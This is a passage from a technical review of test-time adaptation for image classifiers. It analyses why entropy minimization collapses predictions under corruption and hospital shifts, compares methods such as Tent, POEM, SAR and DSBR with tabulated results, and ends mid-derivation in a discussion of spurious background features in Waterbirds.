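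Kang and Guo explain how a batch could meet this condition in vision-language models, of which CLIP is the best known. These models compare an image with a text description of each class and choose the class whose description fits best. They encode the image and each description as vectors of length one, and the score for a class is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, divided by a small constant τ, the temperature.

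If corruption makes the vectors of different images more alike, they may all end up closest to the same description. Let ρ be that class's lead in cosine at some central direction, and let every image vector lie within a distance ε of this direction. Each cosine can then differ by at most ε from its value at the centre, so the class keeps a lead of at least ρ − 2ε for every image. If this is positive,

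p̄_k ≥ 1 − (C − 1) · exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

With ten classes, a temperature of 0.01 and a remaining lead of 0.05, the bound is 1 − 9 · exp(−5), or 94%. Small differences in cosine are enough to give one class nearly all the probability before any adaptation. Kang and Guo found that the average cosine between CLIP's image vectors rose from 0.79 on clean images to 0.92 on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. Tent then assigned the whole stream to one class.

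Their remedy adds a penalty to the average entropy:

L + λ · KL(p̄ ‖ π)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the batch's average prediction p̄ is from π, an estimate of the class frequencies. Kang and Guo prove that if all predictions in a batch are identical, entropy alone has minima only where one class has all the probability. With λ greater than one, the only minimum gives every class some probability.

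In the one-feature example, the penalty would correct for the shift of 3. The classes are equally common but the classifier assigns 92% of images to B, and moving the boundary up to x = 3 restores the balance. This works only if π is roughly correct. If 92% of the images really belonged to B, forcing an even split would create errors. Kang and Guo estimate π from the order in which early images rank the classes, and their method needs an extra memory of past images when images of the same class arrive in long runs.

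### Restoring the old entropies instead of minimizing them

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, used a similar example with class centres at −1 and +1, and let entropy minimization move the boundary for 200 steps. After a shift of 1, the classifier collapsed to a single class. It also collapsed with no shift, even though it started from the best possible boundary.

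The collapse without a shift happens because the classes are so close together. With centres two standard deviations apart, the two distributions merge into a single hump that peaks at the boundary, so moving the boundary to either side lowers the average entropy. With centres at −2 and +2, the density dips between the classes, and the boundary stays in the dip. Even the best boundary therefore stays in place only if few images lie near it.

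Bar and colleagues proposed an alternative, POEM, which aims to match the distribution of entropies that the unadapted model had on familiar images.

1. Before deployment, the method computes the entropies of held-out, unlabelled images from the source data. Let F be their cumulative distribution, so that F(H) is the share of these images with an entropy of at most H.
2. For each new image, the method computes u = F(H), which is the rank of its entropy among the familiar ones. If nothing has changed, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1.
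3. A running estimate ε, between −2 and 2, tracks whether recent values of u tend to lie above or below 0.5. The method then adjusts the rank to Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u.
4. The familiar entropy at the adjusted rank becomes the target H̃ for this image, and the method takes a gradient step on ½(H − H̃)².

Suppose predictions have been more uncertain on new images than on familiar ones, and ε has risen to 1. For an image at rank 0.9, the adjusted rank is 0.855, so the step lowers its entropy slightly. If entropies have become too low, ε is negative and the step raises them. When ε is zero, the target equals the current entropy and the model doesn't change.

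The estimate ε comes from a sequence of bets. The method starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by 1 + ε(u − 0.5) after each image. With ε = 1 and u = 0.9, the money grows by 40%. As long as the entropies have the familiar distribution, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence of a shift. Without a shift, the probability of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%.

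In the example with centres at −1 and +1, matching didn't move the boundary when there was no shift, and it almost fully restored accuracy after a shift of 1. On uncorrupted ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 with group normalization kept its calibration error of 2.4 points, while Tent raised it to 8.9.

On ImageNet-C at severity 5, Bar and colleagues adapted the models one image at a time, with these average accuracies:

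| Method | ResNet-50, group normalization | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 31.4% | 51.7% |
| Tent | 25.5% | 62.2% |
| EATA | 38.6% | 64.1% |
| POEM without filtering and weighting | 32.5% | 60.6% |
| POEM | 38.9% | 67.4% |

The full version of POEM also excludes high-entropy images and gives more weight to low-entropy ones, as EATA does. Without these additions, matching was slightly worse than Tent on the vision transformer. On the ResNet-50, it gained only about a point over the unadapted model, while Tent did worse overall than the unadapted model.

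Matching entropies gives no information about which side of the boundary an image belongs on. In the example with centres at −2 and +2, a shift of 3 gives an average confidence of 95.8%, against 97.7% on familiar images, so matching requires slightly lower entropy. Lowering it from this starting point still moves the boundary down, when it should move up to x = 3. The boundary would stop once the entropies roughly matched, which prevents a full collapse but leaves the boundary in the wrong place.

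The averages also don't show losses on individual corruptions. With the ResNet-50, POEM reduced accuracy from 40.3% to 21.6% on snow and from 18.6% to 9.1% on elastic distortion, whereas EATA improved accuracy on both. Bar and colleagues did not establish whether confident errors caused these losses. They expected POEM to fail under some aggressive shifts, and noted that a change in class frequencies alone can trigger unnecessary adaptation because it changes the distribution of entropies.

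### Lower entropy with the same predictions

In the one-feature example, a method could also lower entropy by scaling up the score without moving the boundary. Doubling the score from 4x to 8x changes no prediction, so accuracy after the shift of 3 stays at 57.9%. But an image of class A at x = 0.5 is wrongly classified with 98% confidence instead of 88%.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, 2026) call this prediction-preserving sharpening and measure it in CLIP. From ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel, they select the images whose predicted class was the same before and after adaptation. Accuracy on these images cannot change, so any rise in confidence comes without a gain in accuracy.

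The tested methods adapt CLIP in different ways. TPT adjusts the text that describes the classes, TPS and DPE adjust the vectors that represent the classes, and TDA compares new images with a store of earlier ones.

| Method | Images with the same prediction | Change in entropy | Change in confidence | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.9% | −0.50 | +12.9 points | +10.5 points |
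| TPS | 65.9% | −1.28 | +29.7 points | +20.3 points |
| TDA | 89.9% | −0.35 | +8.8 points | +8.6 points |
| DPE | 61.2% | −1.21 | +29.5 points | +19.2 points |

All four methods still improved accuracy on ImageNet-A as a whole. TPS, for example, raised it from 47.8% to 58.3%. The gain came from images whose predicted class changed. A fall in average entropy therefore includes both useful corrections and sharpening that corrects nothing, and the average doesn't show how much of the fall comes from each.

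Jiang and colleagues use the original entropies to undo the sharpening. If adaptation has lowered an image's entropy, they divide all the image's scores by the smallest number that restores the original value. This keeps the order of the classes, so no prediction changes. Applied to TPS, the correction lowered the average calibration error over four variants of ImageNet from 28.5 to 8.2 points, compared with 5.0 for unadapted CLIP.

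Sharpening can improve calibration. On Caltech101, a set of ordinary object photographs, unadapted CLIP was less confident than its accuracy justified. DPE reduced the calibration error there from 5.1 to 1.7 points, and restoring the original entropies raised it to 5.4. This correction relies on the unadapted model being reasonably calibrated for the new images. It also doesn't fix errors that were already confident before adaptation.

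### What the two-class model leaves out

A batch normalization layer that recomputes its statistics on the shifted images would remove the shift of 3 completely, because the camera adds the same amount to every image and the layer subtracts the batch mean. The example therefore describes what can happen with layer or group normalization, or with the part of a shift that remains after batch normalization. *RDumb* (2023) tests a toy model with two features and a batch normalization layer under a shift that slightly rotates the data and adds noise. Entropy minimization collapsed in only some of these cases, so correcting the statistics does not rule out collapse.

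The shift in the one-feature example also leaves the classes as separable as before, whereas severe noise may make them less separable. Entropy minimization can make a network rely more on some of its features and less on others, but with a single feature it can only move the boundary or change the scale.

The two-class model makes errors more uniform than they often are in real networks. Every misclassified example of A is predicted as B, so all these errors shift the boundary in the same direction. Errors can be more varied with 1,000 classes, so the two-class model most closely resembles real networks with strong prediction bias.

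Finally, the calculation averages over all images, while real methods update on small batches, so earlier mistakes affect later updates. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) analyses this with two Gaussian classes and a classifier that learns from its own predicted labels. The classifier starts out perfect, but the analysis adds errors to the labels at each step. If a condition on these errors holds for long enough, the two classes merge into one. A classifier that starts with a favourable boundary can therefore still fail over a long stream.

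## Collapse to one class under severe corruption and on slides from another hospital

In the one-feature example, a large shift put most images on one side of the boundary, and entropy minimization then moved the others there too. Real networks can fail in the same way on badly damaged photographs and on tissue images from a hospital not represented in the training data.

### Gaussian noise at severity 3 and severity 5

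In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tracked a model as it collapsed. They ran Tent on ImageNet-C photographs with Gaussian noise, presented in random order. The model was a ResNet-50 with group normalization, chosen because batch statistics are unreliable when batches are small or mix several kinds of corruption.

At severity 3, the network worked well throughout. At severity 5, it began to collapse after about 120 batches (roughly 7,700 of the 50,000 images) and then tended to assign every image to the same class.

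Niu and colleagues also tracked the gradient norm, the overall size of the entropy gradient across the parameters that Tent changes. It stayed within a stable range at severity 3, but at severity 5 it rose suddenly as the collapse began and then fell to almost zero. They inferred that some test images produce large gradients that disrupt the model. Their method, SAR, therefore leaves out high-entropy images and makes the model less sensitive to the large gradients that remain.

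The fall to almost zero is expected because the entropy gradient vanishes when one class has all the probability. Further updates then hardly change the collapsed model.

The rise in gradient norm before that has more than one possible explanation. In the two-class model, the gradient was largest at intermediate confidence. If many uncertain predictions move towards the same class and pass through this range at about the same time, their gradients add up instead of cancelling. The gradient norm would then rise during a collapse even if no single image were unusually harmful.

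### Source accuracy as a predictor

We might expect a model to collapse wherever it is mostly wrong before adaptation, because it then learns from its own mistakes. We can test this with Niu and colleagues' results at severity 5, with one image per update, for a ResNet-50 with group normalization and a vision transformer with layer normalization.

| Corruption, severity 5 | ResNet-50, unadapted | ResNet-50, Tent | Transformer, unadapted | Transformer, Tent |
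|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 18.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 42.2% |
| Shot noise | 19.8% | 2.9% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Impulse noise | 17.9% | 2.5% | 8.2% | 43.3% |
| Motion blur | 21.4% | 18.6% | 33.9% | 55.5% |
| Snow | 40.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% | 16.5% |
| Frost | 47.3% | 23.0% | 26.5% | 16.9% |
| Fog | 33.6% | 1.4% | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| Contrast | 36.3% | 42.2% | 44.1% | 64.7% |
| Pixelation | 28.4% | 49.2% | 44.5% | 67.0% |
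| Average of all 15 | 30.6% | 21.5% | 29.9% | 47.7% |

The ResNet-50 is more accurate on fog than on pixelation before adaptation, yet Tent reduces its accuracy to almost zero on fog and improves it by more than 20 points on pixelation. The transformer's accuracy rises from 8.2% to 43.3% on impulse noise but falls from 6.7% to 1.0% on shot noise. On Gaussian noise, the ResNet-50 starts out nearly twice as accurate as the transformer, but only the ResNet-50 fails. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) re-ran Tent with one image per update and reported nearly the same results for the ResNet-50 on fog (1.5%) and pixelation (49.4%).

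Within each network, source accuracy is still a fair guide to whether Tent will help, but no single threshold separates gains from losses. Tent lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on all eight corruptions where it started below 25%. When each corruption on which Tent raised accuracy is paired with each one on which it lowered accuracy, the first has the higher source accuracy in 39 of 44 pairs for the ResNet-50 and 22 of 26 for the transformer. Pooling both networks reduces this to 162 of 221 pairs, or 73%, where chance would give 50%.

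At severity 3, Tent improved the transformer's accuracy on all 15 corruptions, including frost, where it rose from 33.5% to 60.4%. But Tent lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on frost from 54.0% to 38.8%. Tent is therefore less likely to fail at lower severity, but it still can.

More accurate networks can also fail. Niu and colleagues tested ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with layer normalization, on a harder stream of images sorted by class. At severity 5, Tent lowered ConvNeXt's average accuracy from 47.7% to 29.4%. Even at severity 3, ConvNeXt's accuracy on snow dropped from 63.2% to 22.6%.

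Batch normalization weakens the connection further. The large improvements described earlier for models with low source accuracy, including those Guha Majumdar and Saha measured at severity 5, depended on new normalization statistics. These corrected many predictions before the entropy updates could reinforce them. Networks with group or layer normalization don't get this correction.

### Clusters that cross a fixed boundary

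Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues offer another explanation in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, published in June 2026. They divide the network into two parts, f(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ turns an image x into a list of features and h turns the features into class probabilities. After training, images of the same class form a cluster in feature space, and h sets the boundaries between the clusters. Tent changes only normalization layers, which belong to φ, so these boundaries stay fixed. Collapse then develops in four steps.

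1. The distribution shift pushes part of one class's cluster across a boundary, where it merges with the cluster of another class.
2. The model now predicts the second class too often and the first too rarely. This prediction bias exists before any adaptation.
3. Entropy minimization moves features away from the boundary, on whichever side they happen to be. Nearby images receive similar gradients, so the merged group tightens instead of separating.
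4. Images close to the boundary are drawn into the larger group. The bias grows, and the next update starts from a worse position.

The one-feature example works the same way, except that the boundary moves instead of the images. In both cases, the predictions depend only on where the images lie relative to the boundary.

Nielen and colleagues compared the predicted classes before and after entropy minimization in four cases, all using a ResNet-50 with group normalization. The shares for the two ImageNet-C cases are for the class predicted most often after adaptation.

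| Case | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

Before adaptation, the network labelled a quarter of the foggy photographs as geysers, more than 100 times the true share. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes photographs resemble those of geysers, but did not test this. By the end of adaptation, the network labelled almost every photograph as a geyser.

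The hospital cases come from WILDS-Camelyon, a set of 455,954 small image patches from breast cancer slides. The network predicts whether each patch contains tumour tissue. The five hospitals that supplied the patches use different staining procedures and scanners, so the same kind of tissue can look different from one hospital to another.

Before adapting, a network trained on data from hospital 2 labelled 15.0% of the patches from hospital 5 as tumour, although 50.4% contained tumour, so it missed at least 70% of the tumour patches. After entropy minimization, it labelled every patch as normal.

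Entropy minimization can reduce a bias instead of amplifying it. On hospital 4, it lowered the share of patches labelled normal from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the true 49.8%.

The one-feature example suggests why. There, entropy minimization restored the balance after small shifts but led to collapse after shifts that gave class B more than roughly 75% of the predictions. The two hospitals, at 62.8% and 85.0%, fall on either side of this threshold. The threshold may differ for real features because it depends on the shape and spacing of the clusters.

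The figures for hospital 4 need some caution because two of them cannot describe the same network on the same patches. The paper also lists a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on normal and tumour patches) of 92.2% for this pair before adaptation. But a network that labels 37.2% of patches as tumour when 50.2% contain tumour can find at most 74% of the tumour patches, so its balanced accuracy can be at most 87%.

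Other work has found prediction bias under corruption. *Panda* (2025) compares how often a classifier predicts each class on CIFAR-10-C. Every class in that dataset has the same number of images, so a class predicted far more often than the others indicates bias. Kang and Guo also trace collapse to a bias that corruption introduces, and they observed collapse in nearly all seven vision-language models they tested.

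### Large gradients as a cause or a symptom

Nielen and colleagues tested the earlier explanation that a few images with large gradients cause the collapse. Before any adaptation, they ran the network on each image separately and recorded the gradient norm. They ranked the images by this norm, divided them into groups and ran the full adaptation on each group.

Accuracy was essentially the same in all the groups, although the groups containing images with large gradients should have done worse if those images caused the collapse. Removing the images with the largest gradients did not prevent collapse in the cases that had collapsed before, and including them did no harm in the stable cases. Nielen and colleagues conclude that large gradients result from a collapse already under way.

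The test counts against the idea that certain images are harmful from the start. It is weaker evidence about gradients that become large later, because the ranking used only the original network. An image with a small gradient at first may have a large one after a hundred updates.

### Giving each predicted class the same weight

To counteract prediction bias, Nielen and colleagues propose Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), which changes how much each image counts in the loss. The method aims for a set of images in which every predicted class has the same share. Let ŷ(x) be the predicted class of image x, P(k) the share of predictions that go to class k, and C the number of classes. The desired distribution is

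p*(x) = p(x) / (C · P(ŷ(x)))

where p(x) is the distribution of the incoming images. DSBR cannot choose which images arrive, so it multiplies each image's entropy by the ratio p*(x)/p(x) instead. This gives the loss

L = (1/B) Σ H(pᵢ) / (C · P̂(ŷᵢ))

for a batch of B images, where P̂ is a running estimate of P. The estimate starts at 1/C for every class, and each batch updates it:

P̂(k) ← α · P̂(k) + (1 − α) · B_k/B

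Here B_k is the number of images in the batch that the model assigns to class k. By default, α is 0.9, so each new batch contributes 10% of the estimate.

Suppose a network labels 27 of 32 tissue patches as normal and 5 as tumour. In Tent's loss, the patches labelled normal have a total weight of 27 and those labelled tumour have 5. Once the running estimate matches these shares, DSBR gives each patch labelled normal a weight of 1/(2 × 27/32), or 0.59, and each patch labelled tumour a weight of 1/(2 × 5/32), or 3.2. Both groups then have a total weight of 16.

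The correction builds up gradually. After the first such batch, the estimated shares are 0.53 and 0.47, and the weights are 0.94 and 1.07. After 20 batches with the same split, the weights are about 0.62 and 2.5.

In the one-feature example with a shift of 3, DSBR reverses the direction of the update. Without DSBR, the wrong predictions push the boundary down 2.8 times as strongly as the correct predictions on the other side push it up. The classifier assigns 92.1% of images to B and 7.9% to A, so DSBR gives each image assigned to A 11.7 times the weight of one assigned to B. This makes the upward push about 4.2 times as strong as the downward push, and the boundary moves towards its best position at x = 3.

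With 1,000 classes, the weights can differ much more. On fog, an image labelled as a geyser would have a weight of 1/(1,000 × 0.255), or about 0.004, while an image from a class predicted at an equal share of 0.1% would have a weight of 1. In the same experiment, Tent's predictions concentrated on a single class within a few hundred batches. With DSBR, the same initial bias had disappeared by about batch 400.

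The running estimate is essential when a batch is small compared with the number of classes. A batch of 64 images cannot include all 1,000 ImageNet classes. If each batch had one image and the estimate ignored earlier batches, the predicted class would always have an estimated share of 100%. Every image would then get the same weight, 1/C, so DSBR would become Tent with a smaller loss.

### Results on medical images

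Nielen and colleagues tested DSBR on four medical datasets. Besides Camelyon, they used Histopantum, with 281,142 tissue patches from four types of cancer; MammoBench, with 14,529 mammograms from five collections; and GliomaMRI, with 1,146 three-dimensional brain scans showing three types of tumour. For the tissue datasets, they trained a network on data from one hospital or cancer type and adapted it to another. For MammoBench and GliomaMRI, they trained on all but one collection and adapted to the remaining one.

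Balanced accuracy was measured after adaptation, on a held-out fifth of the new images, because a clinic that keeps using the model will be using the final version. Averaging accuracy over the whole stream can hide a late collapse, since thousands of correct early predictions outweigh the failures at the end.

The comparison included SAR, ROID and DeYO. ROID averages the adapted parameters with the original ones and gives more weight to diverse predictions. DeYO also checks how much a prediction depends on the object's shape. In each cell, the first percentage is for a ResNet and the second is for a vision transformer. GliomaMRI required smaller, three-dimensional versions of both networks.

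| Method | Histopantum | MammoBench | Camelyon | GliomaMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 86.6 / 87.1 | 59.4 / 54.4 | 87.4 / 87.0 | 42.9 / 37.2 |
| Tent | 88.5 / 87.4 | 58.8 / 54.4 | 87.9 / 87.4 | 44.3 / 37.4 |
| SAR | 86.6 / 87.1 | 59.4 / 54.4 | 87.4 / 87.0 | 44.2 / 37.2 |
| ROID | 87.2 / 88.0 | 56.6 / 54.5 | 94.8 / 94.3 | 44.4 / 38.2 |
| DeYO | 76.1 / 87.9 | 60.9 / 55.2 | 92.7 / 93.5 | not applicable |
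| DSBR | 89.9 / 88.8 | 62.7 / 55.2 | 96.5 / 95.6 | 44.0 / 36.5 |

Averaged over the four datasets, DSBR improved on the unadapted ResNets by 4.2 points and on the unadapted transformers by 2.6. ROID came second, with gains of 1.7 and 2.3 points. Most of DSBR's gain came from Camelyon.

Tent slightly improved average accuracy on Camelyon, but on a substantial fraction of the 20 hospital pairs its accuracy fell to about 50%, the chance level. These failures are hard to see in the average. If, hypothetically, four pairs ended at 50% and the other 16 at 97%, the average would be 87.6%, close to the 87.9% measured for the ResNet. DSBR did not collapse on any pair.

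SAR left the balanced accuracy unchanged to the first decimal place on all three two-class datasets, probably because of its settings, although Nielen and colleagues do not discuss this. SAR restores the original parameters when a running average of entropy falls below 0.2, which Niu and colleagues treat as a sign of collapse. They chose this value for 1,000 classes, where entropy can be as high as 6.9. With two classes the maximum is 0.69, and SAR updates only on images with entropy below 0.28. The running average can therefore fall below 0.2 even when a two-class model has not collapsed, and SAR may keep undoing its own updates. Nielen and colleagues used each method's default settings, so the result is weak evidence of how a retuned SAR would perform.

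DeYO did well on Camelyon but lowered the ResNet's accuracy on Histopantum by 10.5 points. It raised the transformer's accuracy on the same dataset by 0.8 points, so the images alone don't explain the loss. DeYO could not run on the brain scans because it relies on altering two-dimensional images.

DSBR helped less where the unadapted model had learned little, because balancing the predictions cannot make up for features the model never learned. On MammoBench, the unadapted transformer was only 4.4 points above chance, and DSBR added 0.8 points. On GliomaMRI, where the models performed poorly even on new scans from the collections they were trained on, DSBR lowered the transformer's accuracy by 0.7 points.

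ROC-AUC shows what DSBR changes. Here it compares classes instead of right and wrong predictions: it is the probability that a random tumour patch gets a higher tumour score than a random normal patch. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on where the boundary lies. On Camelyon, the unadapted ResNets had an average ROC-AUC of 97.0% but a balanced accuracy of only 87.4%, because they mostly ranked the patches correctly but their boundary was in the wrong place.

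DSBR raised the ROC-AUC on Camelyon to 98.8%, while Tent lowered it to 93.9%. On Histopantum, DSBR improved the ResNet's balanced accuracy by 3.3 points, although its ROC-AUC fell from 94.1% to 93.9%. Averaged over the datasets, no method improved ROC-AUC by more than one point. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from moving images to the correct side of the decision boundary, with little improvement in how well the features separate the classes. Setting a separate decision threshold for each hospital might achieve a similar gain without adaptation, but Nielen and colleagues did not test this. Choosing the threshold would require labels or an estimate of how common tumours are.

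### How strong the evidence for prediction bias is

Nielen and colleagues call prediction bias the root cause of collapse. They have good reason to think it matters. The bias is present before adaptation, so it cannot simply result from the collapse, and DSBR, which changes only the images' weights, prevents the collapse on the same data.

The four cases in their comparison, however, differ in more than bias. Hospital 5, where the network collapsed, also had a much lower source accuracy than hospital 4 (64.2% compared with 92.2%). The two photograph cases differ in both severity and type of corruption. Bias also limits accuracy directly, because a network that assigns 85% of images to one of two equally common classes can get at most about 65% right.

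A better test would use cases where predicting the outcome from source accuracy gives the wrong answer. If bias explains the outcome, the ResNet-50 should be much more biased on fog than on pixelation at severity 5, and the transformer should be much more biased on shot noise than on impulse noise, although its accuracy on the two differs by only 1.5 points. Nielen and colleagues report the geyser figure for fog, but not comparable figures for the other three cases.

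Collapse can also start without any bias, as in Bar and colleagues' example, where the two classes overlapped heavily. Nielen and colleagues' claim that collapse does not emerge from a balanced start is therefore too general, though it may hold for the networks they tested.

A strong initial bias does not always lead to collapse. Hwang and colleagues ran recent adaptation methods 100 times on severe fog, and some collapsed in up to two thirds of the runs. All the runs of a method on a given network began with the same bias, so something during adaptation must have determined which runs collapsed.

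Niu and colleagues found similar evidence with SAR. With only SAR's entropy filter, the ResNet-50 ended at 2.4% accuracy on fog images sorted by class. Adding sharpness-aware minimization raised this to 49.3%, without giving the predicted classes equal weight. Changing how the parameters were updated avoided the collapse, even though the initial bias was the same.

These results support the claim that a strong bias makes collapse more likely, but not that it is the "root cause". The bias gives one class too much influence on the updates, and reducing that influence can prevent collapse. Whether collapse occurs also depends on how many images lie near the boundary, the order in which they arrive, and the size and direction of the updates.

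### Where equal weights go wrong

DSBR treats an uneven distribution of predictions as a sign of bias. That is reasonable on Camelyon, where about half the patches contain tumours, and on ImageNet-C, which has the same number of photographs for each class. In a clinic, however, one class may be rare, so uneven predictions may be correct.

If a sixth hospital had tumours in 15% of its patches and the network labelled every patch correctly, 85% of the predictions would be normal and 15% tumour. The shares were the same for hospital 5, where the network missed at least 70% of the tumour patches. DSBR would compute the same weights for both hospitals, because it uses only the predicted shares. If only 5% of the sixth hospital's patches contained tumours and the network still labelled them all correctly, DSBR would weight each tumour prediction 19 times as heavily as each normal one.

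Unequal weights do little harm when the clusters are so far apart that hardly any images lie near the boundary. When the clusters overlap somewhat, unequal weights can move the boundary in the wrong direction. In the one-feature example without a shift, suppose 92% of the images truly belong to class B. The best boundary would be at about x = −0.6, slightly below its original position at zero. DSBR's first updates instead move the boundary up, into class B, because each image labelled A counts about nine times as much as each one labelled B.

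Niu and colleagues objected in 2023 to methods that push predictions towards an equal share for each class, since real data can be unbalanced for long periods. Kang and Guo make a similar objection to any target fixed in advance, because it ignores the actual mix of classes. Using the model's own average prediction as the target doesn't solve the problem either, because that average contains the full bias from the corruption. Accuracy dropped sharply when Kang and Guo tried it.

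Nielen and colleagues tested a temporary class imbalance on ImageNet-C at severity 5 by sorting the images by class. The classes were equally common over the whole stream, but nearly all the images in a batch belonged to the same class. With α = 0.9, DSBR's accuracy on the vision transformer was 42.2% on the sorted images and 64.4% in random order. Plain Tent reached 53.0% on the sorted images. For the ResNet-50, DSBR reached 38.2% on the sorted images and 48.8% in random order.

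At α = 0.9, the running estimate mostly reflects the last ten batches, or 640 images. If each class arrives as a run of 100 images, as in Niu and colleagues' version of this test, those batches cover only about six classes. DSBR therefore treats correct predictions of the current class as bias and reduces their weight. Raising α to 0.99 makes the estimate reflect roughly 100 batches and 64 classes. This improved accuracy on the sorted images to 56.2% for the transformer and 46.8% for the ResNet-50.

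A longer memory helps only if the classes even out over time. At a hospital where tumours are always rare, DSBR could not distinguish a network that misses tumours from one that correctly finds few, even with a more precise estimate of the predicted shares.

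## Waterbirds: confident predictions based on the background

On severe fog and the slides from hospital 5, the networks predicted one class far too often even before they adapted. A classifier can also be confidently wrong while its predictions look balanced. This can happen when the semantic shift changes which features go with which label, as in the earlier example of a duck in a forest.

### Four combinations of bird and background

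Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or mallard, or a landbird.

In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half the birds of each type are on water and half on land. A classifier that used only the background would therefore label exactly half the test images as waterbirds, so DSBR would have no imbalance to correct.

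Bird type and background form four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average is much higher because it weights each group by its share of the training images. After one pass through the training data, average accuracy was already 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. These results are close to those of a model that used only the background, which would score 95% on average and zero on both mismatched groups.

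The same architecture reached a higher worst-group accuracy, 86.0%, when Sagawa and colleagues trained it to minimize the loss on the worst group and stopped early. *HSFM* (2026) attributes such failures more often to the decision rule on top of the features than to a complete lack of useful features. Adaptation might therefore help by shifting weight from the background to the bird.

### Why the most confident predictions can be the wrong ones

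In the training images, the background predicts the bird type well enough to justify high confidence. If the 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of all waterbirds, there are about 1,120 waterbirds and 3,675 landbirds. Landbirds then make up about 98% of the training images with a land background, and waterbirds make up about 85% of those with a water background.

Suppose a classifier adds two scores, one for the background and one for the bird, with positive values favouring "waterbird". The background score is the log odds of "waterbird" in the training images, which is −4.1 for land and +1.8 for water. The table shows the predictions for a waterbird that is hard to recognize (a bird score of 2) and one that is easy to recognize (a bird score of 5).

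| Image | Total score | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to recognize, on water | 3.8 | Waterbird, right | 98% |
| Easy to recognize, on water | 6.8 | Waterbird, right | 99.9% |
| Hard to recognize, on land | −2.1 | Landbird, wrong | 89% |
| Easy to recognize, on land | 0.9 | Waterbird, right | 70% |

When a waterbird appears on water, the bird and background scores agree, and the classifier is confident and correct. When it appears on land, the scores conflict, and the classifier is correct only if the bird narrowly outweighs the background. Its correct predictions are therefore uncertain, and its confident ones are wrong. For waterbirds on land, lower entropy can thus go with lower accuracy, as it did for class A in the one-feature example.

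### Entropy and accuracy in the worst group

In *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) divided the images of the worst group into four parts by the entropy of a trained ResNet-50's predictions. Accuracy was lowest in the part with the lowest entropy, the reverse of the usual pattern.

They also measured the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average error rate among accepted images as the accepted share grows from only the most confident images to all of them. Ranking the images at random would give roughly the group's overall error rate, which was about 35% before adaptation, and a perfect ranking would give about 7%. Entropy gave 56.3%, so in this group it was considerably worse than random ranking.

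Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contribute most to a predicted class. In their examples, all with a confidence of about 100%, the correct predictions relied mainly on the bird and the wrong ones more on the background. A few chosen examples cannot show how common this is, but they are consistent with the reversal in the ranking.

Lee and colleagues reported the entropy ranking only for the worst group, so their results do not show whether low entropy still indicates correctness in the other three groups or in the whole test set.

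### What adaptation does to each group

Lee and colleagues then adapted the model with several methods. Their second dataset, ColoredMNIST, contains red and green handwritten digits, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The colour matches the class in 80% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, so relying on colour is worse than guessing.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
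|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 83.2% | 64.9% | 63.4% | 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.0% | 54.1% | 57.1% | 9.8% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 52.4% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| SAR | 82.6% | 53.4% | 58.4% | 12.4% |
| MEMO | 82.3% | 50.5% | 63.8% | 6.2% |
| DeYO | 87.4% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 67.4% |

Tent hardly changed average accuracy on Waterbirds, but accuracy on the worst group fell by 10.8 points. Other groups must have improved nearly enough to offset this loss. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that adaptation had no effect.

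The entropy filters in EATA and SAR did not protect the worst group on Waterbirds. They remove uncertain images, including many from this group that the model classifies correctly. MEMO makes predictions agree across altered copies of an image, but the usual alterations leave the background recognizable.

Some of the loss may come from the batch normalization statistics. About a quarter of the training images have a water background, compared with half of the test images, so new statistics alone could change the predictions. Lee and colleagues did not measure this effect separately.

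### The argument from latent factors

Lee and colleagues explain the harm with a linear classifier. Each image x has a list of factors v(x), with values between 0 and 1, for properties such as a bird's shape or the presence of water. The label is +1 or −1, and the score is θ·v(x), the sum of the factors weighted by θ.

Two types of factor matter most for an image that the model confidently assigns to +1. CPR ("commonly positively correlated") factors correlate positively with the label +1 in both training and test images. TRAP ("train-time only positively correlated") factors correlate positively with it in training images, but have zero or negative correlation with it in test images. An object's shape is meant to be a CPR factor and its background a TRAP factor.

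An entropy step on image x changes the weights by

Δθ = c · ŷ · v(x)

where ŷ is the predicted label and c is a positive number. This changes the scores of all other images too. The gap between the average scores of the two classes changes by

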